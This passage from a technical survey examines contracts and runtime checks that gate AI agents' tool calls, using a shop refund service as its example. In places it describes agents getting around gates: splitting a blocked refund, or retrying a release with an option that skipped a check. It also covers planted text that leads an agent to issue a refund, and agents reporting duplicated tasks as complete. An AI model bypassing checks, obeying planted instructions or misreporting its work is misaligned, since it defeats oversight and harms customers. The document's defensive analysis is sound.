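A system could collect conditions from several sources and enforce them all. *SEMLOC* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested one such combination, although for finding bugs rather than blocking calls. Its tool, SemLoc, gives a language model a faulty Python function with its passing and failing tests, and the model writes conditions that should hold at particular lines. The lines where conditions fail help to locate the bug.

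The researchers tested Daikon's conditions with the same process on 809 real bugs. The process ranked the faulty line first in 32.2% of the programs when it used the model-written conditions and in 3.8% when it used Daikon's, even though Daikon supplied 78 conditions per program and the models supplied only 3.4. In 451 programs, no failing test violated any of Daikon's conditions.

The comparison favors the models, because they were given the failing tests while Daikon used only the passing ones. A failing test contains information about what the program should do. For example, a test that requires the shop to reject a $60 refund on order A-1042 reveals most of the rule.

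Adding Daikon's conditions to the model's lowered first-place accuracy from 38.4% to 31.1% with gpt-oss-120b and from 24.6% to 22.6% with GPT-5.5. The extra conditions failed at lines unrelated to the bug. Such a mixture would probably do even more harm in a gate, which blocks a call when any one condition fails. If the shop enforced both the correct balance rule and the $100 limit, the limit would still block valid refunds.

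The model-written conditions were often wrong too. Among those that a failing test violated, 52% did not hold in the corrected program either. Some restated the faulty line. SemLoc can tolerate this because it uses a condition only to suggest a repair, then runs the tests to check whether the repair works. A gate that refuses a customer's refund because a condition failed has no such second check.

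### Observed and intended behavior

Inferred contracts can describe three different things, which lead to different decisions about the same refund:

| What the contract describes | Example | $60 refund with $15 left | $140 refund for a $140 coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the code does | The refunded total rises by the amount | Allowed | Allowed |
| What callers have done so far | The amount is below $100 | Allowed | Blocked |
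| What callers ought to do | The amount is at most the balance left | Blocked | Allowed |

The balance rule and the $100 limit both held in all five runs, and nothing in the log shows that the first is a requirement and the second an accident of what people bought. A gate that enforced every condition that held would stop the $60 refund, but it would also stop the coat refund. To keep the balance rule and drop the limit, the shop has to know what callers ought to do.

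A contract derived from code can also rule out a bad call if the code rejects it, as in the Move example. In that case the service already prevents the damage, and a gate adds only an earlier error message. The rejection may also be unintended. If a programmer left in a $50 limit from testing, the analysis would include it in the contract.

Evidence of what callers ought to do has to come from someone who set or knows the rule. It may be in documentation, a test that expects a rejection, or a bug report about a refund that should not have gone through. The shop's rule may appear only in a returns policy that no programmer has attached to the API.

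A language model can sometimes suggest the rule without any of these, because it is common knowledge that a refund shouldn't exceed the payment. It is much less likely to guess that this shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above $200. Traces and code can still help by producing a short list of candidate rules, such as a $100 limit on refunds, that the shop's owner could quickly accept or reject.

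## False alarms when specifications are checked at run time

Even a rule that a person wrote after carefully reading the documentation can be wrong about particular calls. The best evidence of how often this happens comes from runtime verification, which checks a program against specifications while the program runs. Runtime verification is the closest older counterpart to checking an agent's tool calls, because it checks real calls with real arguments in the order they happen.

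### Monitoring the tests of 200 Java projects

*How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs* (Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues, 2019) tested 199 specifications that other researchers had published. People had written 182 of them by hand from sentences in Java's documentation about what a programmer "must" or "should" do, and a mining tool had inferred the other 17 from recorded runs. The team ran the tests of 200 open-source projects while the tool JavaMOP checked for violations.

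One of the hand-written specifications requires a program to hold a lock while it goes through a list that several threads share. JavaMOP checks it in four steps:

1. When the program creates a shared list, JavaMOP starts tracking it.
2. When the program requests an iterator for the list, JavaMOP notes whether the program holds the lock.
3. Each time the program uses the iterator, JavaMOP checks for the lock again.
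4. If the lock is missing at either point, JavaMOP prints a message with the line number.

This check found a real bug in TestNG, a widely used testing tool, and its developers accepted the fix.

At least two researchers read most of the violations they inspected, and a third confirmed those that looked like bugs. This is what they found:

| | Hand-written | Mined |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications monitored | 182 | 17 |
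| Violations inspected | 652 | 200 |
| Real bugs | 110 | 4 |
| False alarms | 530 | 186 |
| Too hard to judge | 12 | 10 |
| False alarm rate | 82.81% | 97.89% |
| Specifications that found a bug | 11 | 3 |

The false-alarm rates exclude violations that were too hard to judge, so the 82.81% for hand-written specifications is 530 of the 640 violations that could be judged. Precision is therefore about 17% for the hand-written specifications, no better than MUDetect's on source code, and about 2% for the mined ones.

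The 114 real violations came from 97 different bugs, because some of the violations were in libraries that several projects shared. Two of the bugs were already fixed. The researchers reported the other 95. Developers accepted or fixed 76, rejected 3 and had not yet responded to 16.

Both false alarm rates would probably have been higher if the researchers had not filtered the specifications. They considered 21 hand-written specifications broken or unable to find real bugs, and ignored the about 4,700 violations of them. Two of these specifications reported a violation at every use of certain basic operations. If all the ignored violations were false alarms, counting them would raise the rate for hand-written specifications to about 98%. The researchers filtered the mined specifications even more strictly, discarding 206 of 223 as too large, irrelevant to most projects or obviously wrong.

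The study first appeared in 2016 as *How Good Are the Specs?* by Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues. The 2019 version has the same false alarm rates and adds a second experiment on 18 other projects. By then, developers had accepted 76 bugs, up from 74.

Both versions also give a second false-alarm rate for mined specifications, 96.69%, which covers only the three that found a bug. *Mining Specifications from Documentation Using a Crowd*, by Sun, Brown and colleagues, cites it as the rate for all 17, which is actually 97.89%. The mistake makes little practical difference. It is more misleading to compare the 96.69% with the 45.51% that the study gives for the 11 hand-written specifications that found bugs, because the 45.51% counts each specification equally, while the 96.69% counts each violation equally. Counted by violation, the hand-written rate is 250 out of 360, or 69%.

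### Why hand-written specifications misfired

The specification with the most inspected violations requires a program to call `hasNext()` before `next()`, the standard example in research on API misuse. It produced 150 false alarms and found 4 bugs. Like the detectors that mine source code, it often flagged programs that ensured in another way that an element existed, for example by adding one just beforehand.

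Other specifications prohibited too much. One reports any change to a map while the program is looping over it:

```java
for (String item : stock.keySet()) {
    stock.put(item, 0);              // allowed: changes an existing value
    // stock.put(item + "-old", 0);  // an error: adds a new key
}
```

Java allows the first change, but the specification treats both as violations. The researchers inspected nine of the violations it reported, and all nine were false alarms. When they asked JavaMOP's developers about this rule, one replied that a specification's author has to choose between accuracy and simplicity. An author can write a detailed rule, or write a simple one and sort out the false alarms by hand, but a gate doesn't leave time to sort them out by hand.

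Two more specifications reported calls to `close()` that had no effect, such as closing a stream twice. These specifications caused 113 false alarms, about a fifth of the total. The calls departed from good practice but did no harm.

Sometimes the programmer had met the requirement in a way the specification did not cover. One rule requires a program to call `flush()`, which pushes any waiting data through a stream, before it reads the result. In one project, the code called `flush()` on the right object but referred to it by a more general type. JavaMOP did not count the call, so the researchers reported a bug that did not exist, and the developer rejected the report.

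A rule can also be correct in general but unnecessary in a particular program. The developers of XStream, a library for converting data, did not accept that a missing lock was a bug, because they already tell users in the documentation not to share the library between threads during setup. No record of the calls would have shown that instruction.

The wording of the documentation was also a poor guide to which rules to trust. Each hand-written specification had a label of error, warning or suggestion, based partly on how strongly the documentation was phrased. Rules labelled as errors had a false alarm rate of 91%, compared with 77% for warnings and 88% for suggestions. In the second experiment, rules labelled as errors had the lowest rate, but it was still 80%. A developer who enforced only those rules would therefore still stop a lot of correct code.

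### The few specifications that found most of the bugs

Most of the real bugs came from three specifications:

| Specification | Real bugs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Flush or close a stream before reading its result | 55 | 68 |
| Hold the lock while going through a shared collection | 19 | 3 |
| Don't convert empty or missing text to a `long` number | 14 | 8 |
| Call `hasNext()` before `next()` | 4 | 150 |
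| Seven others that found a bug | 18 | 21 |
| 31 others that found none | 0 | 280 |

The first three specifications found 80% of the bugs. Without the `hasNext()` rule and the 31 specifications that raised only false alarms, the false alarm rate would have been 49% instead of 83%, with 106 real bugs and 100 false alarms. The other 119 hand-written specifications never reported a violation.

The second experiment used 18 new projects, which were larger and more actively maintained. It is a fairer test, because rules picked as the best after seeing the results look better than they are. The researchers inspected all 742 violations of the 161 specifications they had kept, and about 86% were false alarms (the paper's tables differ slightly). The flush rule again found the most bugs, with 63 bugs and 30 false alarms, and the rule about locks found 3 bugs with no false alarms. The `hasNext()` rule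 again did badly, with 13 bugs and 183 false alarms. So a trial on one set of programs helps predict which rules will work on another.

The number of real bugs is less certain than the number of false alarms. In the first experiment, 37 of the 55 bugs found by the flush rule were in one project, the date library Joda-Time, mostly in tests that repeated similar code. Its developers accepted every fix, but said of one fix that they were "not convinced it is necessary". In the second experiment, developers had accepted 13 reports and rejected 16 by publication. Fifteen of the rejections came from one project whose developers thought adding `hasNext()` checks everywhere would clutter their tests.

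### The Python studies

False alarms were less common in Python. For *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (2025), Shen, Yaseen and colleagues wrote 73 specifications for Python and some of its popular libraries. Their tool, PyMOP, checked them during 290,133 tests from 1,463 projects. The researchers inspected a selection of 240 different violations and judged 121 to be real bugs, 103 false alarms and 16 too difficult to assess. If we leave out the difficult cases, as the Java study did, the false alarm rate is 46%.

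But the researchers did not choose their sample at random, and they counted bugs generously. Of the 121 bugs, they left 10 unreported because the violation was intentional, for example in a test of error handling, and another 6 because fixing them would have made no difference. Counting these 16 as false alarms would raise the false alarm rate to 53%. Developers had confirmed or fixed 44 of the 93 reported bugs and rejected 12. Of the 44, 17 involved a rule that recommends sets over lists for faster lookups, which is useful advice but doesn't justify stopping a call.

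One of the rules addresses a problem that Meyer warned about in 1992, when a condition becomes false between the check and the call. For example, a program checks that it is allowed to read a file and then opens it, but an attacker may replace the file in between. PyMOP found this problem in mycli, a popular database tool, and the developers accepted a fix that removed the separate check and handled any error on opening the file. The refund service could similarly check the balance inside `issue_refund` instead of relying on an earlier `get_order`.

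Some false alarms had causes similar to those in Java, such as rules that were too strict or did not allow for valid uses. Others occurred because PyMOP could not monitor everything the program did. For example, it could miss a library's access to a file and then report that the program never used the file. A gate for the refund service would have the same problem if a human colleague had verified the customer by phone.

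*PyMOP*, an update by Shen, Yaseen and colleagues (2026), has similar results. Using 81 specifications and 839 projects, the researchers inspected 271 violations and found 156 real bugs and 100 false alarms. Developers confirmed or fixed 84 of the bugs.

Monitoring also slows programs down. The Java tests took 4.3 times as long on average with all 182 hand-written specifications. In the 2025 study, the Python tests took 12.3 times as long on average, with a median of 5.8. The 2026 study used a slower but more thorough way of recording calls, and its average was 26 times, or 180 times when PyMOP also monitored libraries. The slowdown should matter less for agents, at least when the rules are simple. An agent makes relatively few calls, while a program can make millions in a second, and comparing a refund with a balance takes almost no time compared to waiting for the model.

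### False alarms and false blocks

A false alarm takes up somebody's attention. In the first Java experiment, each of the two initial reviewers spent between 4 and 54 minutes on a violation. Inspecting violations and reporting bugs took about 1,200 hours in total, or nearly 13 hours per reported bug. But the programs kept running, because JavaMOP only printed a message.

If JavaMOP had blocked every call it flagged, each false alarm would have wrongly stopped a call and harmed whoever needed it to succeed.

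False blocks can also far outnumber false reports, because a report covers a place in the code, while a block stops a single call. On the hand-written Java tests, the 42 inspected specifications were violated 299,753 times, but at only 533 places. A developer who decides that one of these places is fine can ignore every later violation there, whereas a gate would have blocked the call each time. An agent has no fixed calling code, so a developer can't mark a place as safe, but can still correct the rule.

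A shop could instead have the gate ask a person to approve each suspicious call. A false alarm would then delay a valid call rather than block it, but this works only if the person keeps paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 93% of permission requests, and that over time people stop looking closely at what they approve.

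The Java and Python results do not measure how many correct calls a gate would stop. The 82.81% is the share of reports that were wrong, not the share of correct calls that caused a report. Legunsen and colleagues also used only projects whose tests all passed, so developers had probably already fixed many of the more obvious bugs. The same specifications might have a lower false alarm rate on worse code because it would contain more real violations.

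### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose the shop's agent makes 1,000 calls, of which 2% are bad, and the gate stops 90% of the bad calls and 3% of the good ones.

- There are 20 bad calls, and the gate stops 18 of them.
- There are 980 good calls, and the gate stops about 29 of them.

The gate makes about 47 blocks in total, and only 38% of them are right, even though it handles 97% of good calls and 90% of bad ones correctly. In general, if b is the share of calls that are bad, c is the share of bad calls that the gate catches, and s is the share of good calls that it stops:

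precision = b × c / (b × c + (1 − b) × s)

The table shows how the same gate would do with other error rates, per 1,000 calls:

| Bad calls | Right blocks | False blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.5 | 30 | 13% |
| 2% | 18 | 29 | 38% |
| 10% | 90 | 27 | 77% |

If the shop switches to a model that makes fewer mistakes, the gate's precision falls even though the gate hasn't changed. For nine out of ten blocks to be right when 2% of calls are bad, the gate could block only 2 of the 980 good calls, or about 0.2%.

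A gate with low precision may still be worth having. In the first example, the gate prevents 18 bad calls but makes 29 false blocks, so it is worth having if a bad call does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a false block. This is likely for refunds that the shop can't recover, but less likely for routine emails.

False blocks also add up over a task. If the gate stops 3% of good calls and its mistakes are independent, a task of 20 correct calls has a 46% chance of at least one false block (1 − 0.97²⁰). In practice, the mistakes would probably cluster. For example, a gate that requires `verify_customer` would stop every refund in the kettle recall and perhaps none in an ordinary week.

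Thirty rules that each block one good call in a thousand, with no overlap, would together block 3% of good calls. A developer can easily reach that rate without writing any very bad rule. Each new rule therefore has to prevent enough damage to justify its own false blocks.

### Retrying after a false block

A false block may disrupt an agent's work only slightly, since agents can respond to errors that nobody planned for. Anthropic makes this argument about auto mode, in which a model checks many of Claude Code's actions before they run. Auto mode is now the default on four of the company's subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. Anthropic writes that a false block therefore requires only one retry and that the agent usually finds another path.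 It reports that auto mode blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, but it does not report how often the agent goes on to finish the task.

The harm from a false alarm depends on whether the agent has another way to complete the task. Suppose the gate wrongly requires a second verification of a customer whom a colleague has already verified. The agent can run `verify_customer` again and repeat the refund, and the customer loses a minute. But suppose the gate enforces the false $100 limit on the refund for the $140 coat. No single call can give the customer the right amount. The agent can give up, ask a person, or send $100 and then $40.

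Splitting the refund would get the customer her money, but it would also bypass the gate. If the limit were real, the same behavior would be a serious failure. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that failed a check before releasing software and tried again with an option that skipped the check. A high rate of successful retries could therefore mean that false blocks do little harm, or that the gate is easy to bypass.

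As an illustration, suppose a gate blocks 3% of good calls, and agents recover from these false blocks as often as the agents with documentation in *Agent-Diff* recovered from failed commands (54.8%). About 24% of 20-call tasks would then fail because of the gate. If agents recovered 90% of the time, about 6% would fail. Agents might recover less often from false blocks than from ordinary errors, because looking up the correct value helped the agents in *Agent-Diff*, and after a false block the value is already correct.

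Repeated false blocks can also end a task. Auto mode hands control to a person after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, and stops the program if nobody is available. This limit is sensible when an agent keeps trying to do something dangerous, but it also applies when the blocked actions are correct. Stopping halfway through a task may be worse than refusing at the start, for example if the agent has already canceled an order and then can't refund it.

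To find out whether retries make false blocks cheap, researchers could take tasks that an agent completes correctly without a gate, and run them again while rejecting some of the correct calls at random. They would have to do this many times, since the agent may act differently on each run, and compare the results with runs that had no rejections. The most useful measurements would be:

- how many tasks still end in the correct state, according to the shop's records and not the agent's own report;
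- how much time and how many extra calls each rejection costs;
- how often the agent leaves a task half finished;
- how often it gets around the gate, both here and in a separate set of tasks where the rejection is right.

The researchers should report results separately for rejections that leave another permitted way to finish the task and rejections that don't. Otherwise, many easy cases like the second verification could hide cases like the coat.

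## Preconditions and postconditions on a single tool call

A useful contract for `issue_refund` has to stop the $60 refund on order A-1042 and let the $15 one through. For refunds that a customer asks for, the precondition has three parts:

- The order exists.
- The shop has verified the customer who owns it.
- The amount is above zero, and at most what she paid for the order minus what the shop has already refunded.

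The postcondition is that the shop's records contain exactly one new refund, on that order and for that amount. In symbols, with o for the order, a for the amount, and R and R′ for the shop's refunds before and after the call:

```
Precondition:   o ∈ Orders
                and verified(owner(o))
                and 0 < a ≤ paid(o) − refunded(o)

Postcondition:  R′ = R ∪ {r}, where r is not in R,
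                r.order = o and r.amount = a
```

A call that satisfies both the precondition and the postcondition also preserves the shop's invariant. The new refunded total is refunded(o) + a, and since a is at most paid(o) − refunded(o), the total is at most paid(o).

Here are three calls on A-1042, where the customer paid $60 and has already had $45 back:

| Call | Customer verified? | Amount | Result |
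|---|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund("A-1042", 15)` | Yes | 15 ≤ 15 | Allowed. The records show one new refund of $15. |
| `issue_refund("A-1042", 60)` | Yes | 60 > 15 | Refused. Only $15 is left. |
| `issue_refund("A-1042", 15)` | No | 15 ≤ 15 | Refused. The agent must run `verify_customer` first. |

The words "exactly one" matter because a looser postcondition, such as "no new refund has the wrong amount", would also be true if the service paid nothing. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, call a check vacuous if it passes whenever the thing it checks is absent. They found 47 such checks in their own catalogue of agent workflows, in code that had already passed review.

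They also warn about "self-attestation", where the party being checked supplies the value that the check uses. If `issue_refund` took an argument called `customer_verified`, an agent could set it to true. The check has to read the verification and the balance from records that the agent can't edit.

### How ToolGate applies contracts

ToolGate, the system in which Liu and colleagues give every tool a Hoare triple, keeps a store of trusted facts. Each fact has a name, a value and a type. The store starts with facts from the user's request, and a tool result can enter it only after a check. A call goes through six steps:

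1. The model outputs a marker to request a tool, with a short description of what it needs.
2. A search picks the ten tools whose descriptions fit best, and a ranking model gives each a probability.
3. ToolGate removes the tools whose preconditions are false according to the store.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and draws a tool from them.
5. It runs the tool and checks the result against the postcondition.
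6. If the postcondition holds, ToolGate adds the result to the store and shows it to the model. If not, it discards the result, marks the tool as failed and tries another.

The rescaling in step 4 uses this formula, where p(t) is the ranking model's probability for tool t, and ok(t) is 1 if the tool's precondition holds and 0 otherwise:

p*(t) = p(t) × ok(t) / (sum of p(u) × ok(u) over all candidates u)

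Suppose the ranking model gives `issue_refund` 0.5, `verify_customer` 0.3 and `get_order` 0.2, but nobody has verified the customer yet. `issue_refund` is excluded because its precondition isn't met, so `verify_customer` rises to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and `get_order` to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. An agent that tried to issue the refund too early is now likely to verify the customer first.

However, the precondition in ToolGate's definition depends only on the store, and the published algorithm checks it before generating the call's arguments. In the paper's two worked examples, the precondition requires only that the store contains a search query or a location. Such a precondition could require a verified customer, but it couldn't compare $60 with the $15 left unless the proposed amount was already in the store. But the researchers count invented values and badly formatted arguments among the precondition failures,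 so the version they tested apparently checked arguments too.

### What the ToolGate experiments measured

Liu and colleagues compared ToolGate with five other methods on ToolBench, a collection of over 16,000 web APIs, and MCP-Universe, a set of tasks on live MCP servers. The simplest method was ReACT, in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. The strongest was ToolChain*, which searches for a good sequence of calls. These are the shares of tasks that each completed with GPT-5.2:

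| Tasks | ReACT | ToolChain* | ToolGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, group 1 | 63.5% | 82.8% | 85.5% |
| ToolBench, group 2 | 65.0% | 90.5% | 93.0% |
| ToolBench, group 3 | 58.3% | 88.5% | 91.8% |
| MCP-Universe, location navigation | 18.9% | 30.0% | 35.5% |
| MCP-Universe, repository management | 24.2% | 39.4% | 45.5% |
| MCP-Universe, financial analysis | 65.0% | 85.0% | 90.0% |

ToolGate has a large lead over ReACT but only a small one over ToolChain*. On ToolBench, it led ToolChain* by 2.5 to 4.3 percentage points across the four models tested. The MCP-Universe domains are small, so the six-point lead in repository management is two extra tasks out of 33. Still, ToolGate completed more tasks than ToolChain* in every group with every model, which would be unlikely if contracts made no difference.

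A model also judged whether each solution was better than a reference solution. By this measure, ToolGate did worse than ToolChain* on the third ToolBench group with two of the four models tested. With one of them, DeepSeek V3.2, ToolGate beat the reference in 81.3% of comparisons and ToolChain* did so in 88.8%.

To see which half of the contract mattered more, they switched off each in turn. With GPT-5.2, the average success rate on MCP-Universe changed as follows:

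| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full ToolGate | 57.0% |
| No precondition checks | 52.5% |
| No postcondition checks | 46.2% |
| Neither | 37.6% |
| ToolChain*, for comparison | 51.5% |

The postconditions contributed more than the preconditions, probably because they catch useless results. ToolGate rejected 29.4% of tool calls on MCP-Universe, and 6.3% of all calls failed the postcondition because the result was empty. An agent that notices an empty search result can search elsewhere. Only 4.1% of all calls failed because an earlier step was missing, which is the kind of failure that matters when an agent issues a refund without first verifying the customer.

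All of these numbers measure task success. The paper's examples look up videos and the weather, so a wrong call wastes a little time. Liu and colleagues did not count how many harmful calls the contracts prevented or how many rejections were false blocks, so the experiments don't show how well contracts would protect a refund service.

The ToolGate paper also says little about where the contracts came from. It describes extracting "structured functional representations" from the tools' documentation, but does not explain whether people or a model turned these into conditions, or how often the conditions were right. One of its examples looks like a false rejection. A user asks about the weather in New York, and the tool returns 72 degrees and sunny. The postcondition also requires the humidity, so ToolGate discards the answer and calls another weather service.

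### Making the agent prove the precondition

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives the agent more of the work by requiring it to attach to each call a mathematical proof that the call respects the contract. A program named the Airlock holds the credentials, checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is valid.

The proof is about a model of the tool, written D(i, s, s′). This is true if a call with input i that starts in state s could pass through or end in state s′. To add a precondition Pre, the designer restricts the model:

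D_restricted(i, s, s′) = Pre(i, s) and D(i, s, s′)

The tool's code stays the same. The agent must prove that the restricted model contains at least one possible outcome. When Pre is false it contains none, so the agent can't get a call accepted without proving Pre. The agent must also prove that every possible outcome satisfies the contract's general clauses, such as the rule that refunds never exceed payments.

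The proof has to hold in every state consistent with what the agent can see. If the agent can see that order A-1042 has $15 left to refund, proving that a $15 refund is allowed takes one line of arithmetic. If the shop hides the balance, then as far as the agent can tell the order might have nothing left, so there is no valid proof for a refund of any size.

An ordinary gate must determine whether a condition is true, so it can only use conditions that a program can decide quickly. The Airlock only has to check a proof that the agent supplies, so a contract can include conditions that are hard to decide. However, the agent may fail to find a proof for a valid call.

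Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's clauses hold at every moment, even if the agent is malicious. The result depends on seven assumptions, none of which requires the agent to cooperate:

- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The tool models include everything that can happen during a call, including changes made by other people.
- The Airlock's own control routine starts the contract in a permitted state and keeps it in one between calls.
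- The Airlock runs as designed, and executes exactly the call that the agent proved.
- The records describe the world correctly.
- The clauses express the protection that the parties want.
- The agent has no other way to act.

For the shop, the assumption about the records would fail if the payment provider sent $20 when the log said $15. The assumption about other ways to act would fail if the agent could find the provider's password in a file. A proof can't establish either assumption, so the shop would need evidence about its provider and its own access controls. The researchers checked their theorems with the proof assistant Lean but left a practical evaluation to later work. They recommend that the evaluation measure whether agents find proofs in time, and that it report rejected calls next to violations so that a system can't look safe by refusing every call.

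### A successful refund with a bad reply

ToolGate's rule for failed postconditions is risky when a call has side effects, because discarding the reply doesn't undo them. Suppose an order has $45 left to refund and the agent correctly refunds $15. The money goes out, but the reply lacks a required field, so the postcondition fails. ToolGate would discard the reply, leave the balance in its store at $45 and try the next suitable tool. If the shop has another tool that can send money, the customer gets $15 twice, and both calls satisfy the precondition.

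The gate should therefore check the effect separately from the reply. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a wrapper that checks whether the postcondition holds before it retries a call. The result can be true, false or unknown, and the wrapper retries only if it is false. The paper points out that somebody who understands the task has to write the postcondition, since a system can't infer the full intended effect from the call alone.

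Looking before retrying works only if the effect is already visible. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on six simulated services, injecting network faults and comparing each run with a hidden record of what the services had done. The table shows how often the six stronger models caused a duplicate:

| What went wrong | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The action succeeded but the reply timed out | 0.5% |
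| The action succeeded but the service reported an error | 8% |
| The request was still on its way when the agent gave up waiting | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

The strong models nearly always checked before retrying, which solved the problem of lost replies. But if a refund request is delayed, the agent checks, finds no refund and sends another request, and the customer is refunded twice when the original arrives. Li proves that checking alone can't prevent this unless the agent knows the longest time a request can take. Until it arrives, a late request looks the same to the agent as a lost one, so any policy that retries lost requests will also retry late ones.

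A better solution is to make the operation idempotent, so that repeating a call has no further effect. The caller attaches an identifier called an idempotency key, and the service carries out the request for each key at most once. When Li added keys to every action that needed them, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of faulty runs. None of the 432 retries of late requests that reused the original key produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key on the first attempt or changed it for the retry, so the program around the model should attach the key itself.

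The shop also has to change its contract. Suppose the $15 refund on A-1042 goes through and the agent retries with the same key. Nothing is left on the order, so the original precondition would block the retry. If the retry did run, it would create no new refund, and the original postcondition would fail. With a key k, the contract becomes:

```
Precondition:   k already belongs to a refund of a on o,
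                or k is unused and the original precondition holds

Postcondition:  exactly one refund has the key k,
                and it is for amount a on order o
```

Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent, the action, its arguments and a time window. If a customer returns two $15 mugs from the same order, both refunds could get the same key, and the service would ignore the second. Using a claim number as the key, with one claim for each returned item, would avoid this.

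Some operations, such as sending an email, often accept no key. In Li's tests, agents caused fewer duplicates when they couldn't look up the result (13%) than when they could (28% to 31%). Without a way to check, they usually asked a person. When one safeguard told the model that it would verify before any retry, GPT-6 Sol asked for help less often and caused more duplicates from late requests (71% instead of 50%).

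The shop can't rely on the agent to report the mistake, either. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. Agents were also no more careful with actions that can't be undone. For emails and other irreversible actions, the gate therefore has to check before the call, and after an unclear failure it should refer the decision to a person.

### A state that changes after the check

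Now suppose the gate checks order A-1042 and finds $15 left to refund, but a colleague refunds that $15 just before the agent's call runs. The gate allows the call because the $15 was still available when it checked, and the customer gets $75 back on a $60 order.

Defenses on the agent's side help only a little. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) tested rewritten prompts, state monitoring and combined tools on 66 tasks. All three together reduced the share of vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies the same problem in browser agents, where a web page can change after the agent has chosen what to click but before the click takes effect.

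For a balance in a database, the service can check and update in a single step:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET refunded = refunded + 15
WHERE id = 'A-1042' AND paid - refunded >= 15;
```

The database applies only one such change to an order at a time. If the colleague's refund came first, the condition is false, so the command changes nothing and the service rejects the agent's refund.

This command reserves the $15 but doesn't send it. The payment provider is a separate company, and *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) notes that a ledger and an outside tool generally can't share one atomic transaction. It proposes recording the authorised action in the ledger first, then calling the tool with a key tied to that entry. Ciliberto and colleagues similarly record each payment before sending it, and keep the entry even if the request times out. If the shop's program crashes halfway through, it can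 find the reserved refund and send it again with the same key.

Permissions can become outdated, just as balances can. A manager might approve a refund and change her mind before the money goes out. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested one check before the tool call and another when the change takes effect. In a small scripted test, the early check rejected six attempts and the late one rejected three more, including one where somebody had withdrawn the approval after the early check.

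A guard can also be too strict. If it refuses a call whenever anything in the record has changed since the agent read it, it will block the $15 refund after the customer updates her address, even though the refund is still correct. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) describes an earlier system that avoids such false blocks by separating changes in a record's version from changes that conflict with the decision. The `UPDATE` command above does the same for the balance, because it tests only the condition that matters.

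### Conditions that need judgement

The shop may want to refund only reasonable complaints. No formula can decide whether "the blue is darker than in the photo" is a good reason to return a lamp, so the shop has to appoint a person or a model to judge.

Ciliberto and colleagues do this with an "expert" that the parties choose in advance, such as a given model with a fixed prompt. In their example, a travel agency's agent wants to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The contract requires a rating of at least 7, and the expert gives the hotel a 5. When the agent asks again, the system returns the recorded 5, so repeated requests can't produce a higher rating.

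The gate then checks whether the assessor accepted the complaint, which a program can easily look up. The assessor may still accept an unreasonable complaint, because a customer can write persuasively about a lamp she broke herself, just as a hotel can write its description to win a high rating. The shop should test the assessor on difficult and dishonest complaints before relying on it.

A model assessor is safest as an extra condition. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that if a call must pass both a fixed check and a model's judgement, the model can't let through anything the fixed check would have stopped, and can only add false blocks. If a customer fools the assessor about A-1042, the balance rule still limits the loss to $15. But the assessor is the only protection against unreasonable complaints that satisfy the fixed rules.

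A human assessor may catch more, but people stop paying attention when they have to approve everything. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, suggest asking for confirmation only when an action is ambiguous or the stakes are high. The shop could let a model assess small claims and send large or doubtful ones to its staff.

### A valid call prompted by planted text

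A call can satisfy every condition even though nobody legitimate asked for it. Suppose a verified customer asks where her parcel is and forwards a delivery notice that contains the hidden sentence "refund the rest of order A-1042". The agent obeys and refunds $15. The call satisfies every condition because the order exists, the customer is verified, and exactly $15 was left to refund.

The travel example from Ciliberto and colleagues includes a planted email with instructions for the agent to send a passport to an address that the contract does not approve. The Airlock blocks this action. It does not detect the planted text, however, and would not block a planted instruction to take a permitted action, such as booking a well-rated hotel within the budget. A contract therefore limits an attacker to the actions it permits.

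To block the $15 refund, the gate needs a record of where the request came from. Doshi and colleagues propose that tools label their data as private or public and as trusted or untrusted, and that a separate program check the labels before each call. The program would block some combinations of labels, allow others and prompt the user about the rest. The shop could then require that a refund request come from the customer's own words and not from a document she forwarded.

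A model reads everything in one context, so any text in it may influence any later call. If the gate treats every call made after the model reads a forwarded notice as untrusted, it will block legitimate refunds too. *CaMeL*, an earlier system described in *Atomicity for Agents*, separates planning from execution and checks the later calls against explicit policies. A second difficulty is specific to customer service. The real request also arrives by email, and a label for the whole message can't separate the customer's question from the notice below it.

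Doshi and colleagues tested their idea only in a formal model of a calendar agent. An automatic search quickly found ways for the agent to leak private appointments without the rules, but found none among the sequences it covered when the rules were in place. They had not yet built a gate that works with real agents.

The shop could avoid much of the problem by having customers make claims on a form instead of in the conversation. The customer would choose the order and the item, and the shop's program would create a claim number. The agent could pass this number to `issue_refund` but couldn't create one. A planted sentence would then have no claim to refer to. Unlike the original contract, the form would also prevent the agent from guessing which of two orders the customer meant. The disadvantage is an extra step for customers who would rather write an email.

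### Who is responsible for the precondition

Design by contract makes the caller responsible for meeting the precondition, which works when the caller is a programmer who can correct her code. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that text can't bind an agent in the same way, because the agent may make mistakes, follow planted instructions or serve someone else's interests. Punishing the agent afterwards would not help much, since it may have no reason to care about the penalty, and compensation can't undo every kind of harm.

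The responsibility has to move to ordinary code, either in the program around the model or in the tool. They have access to different information:

| Condition | Best place to check it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
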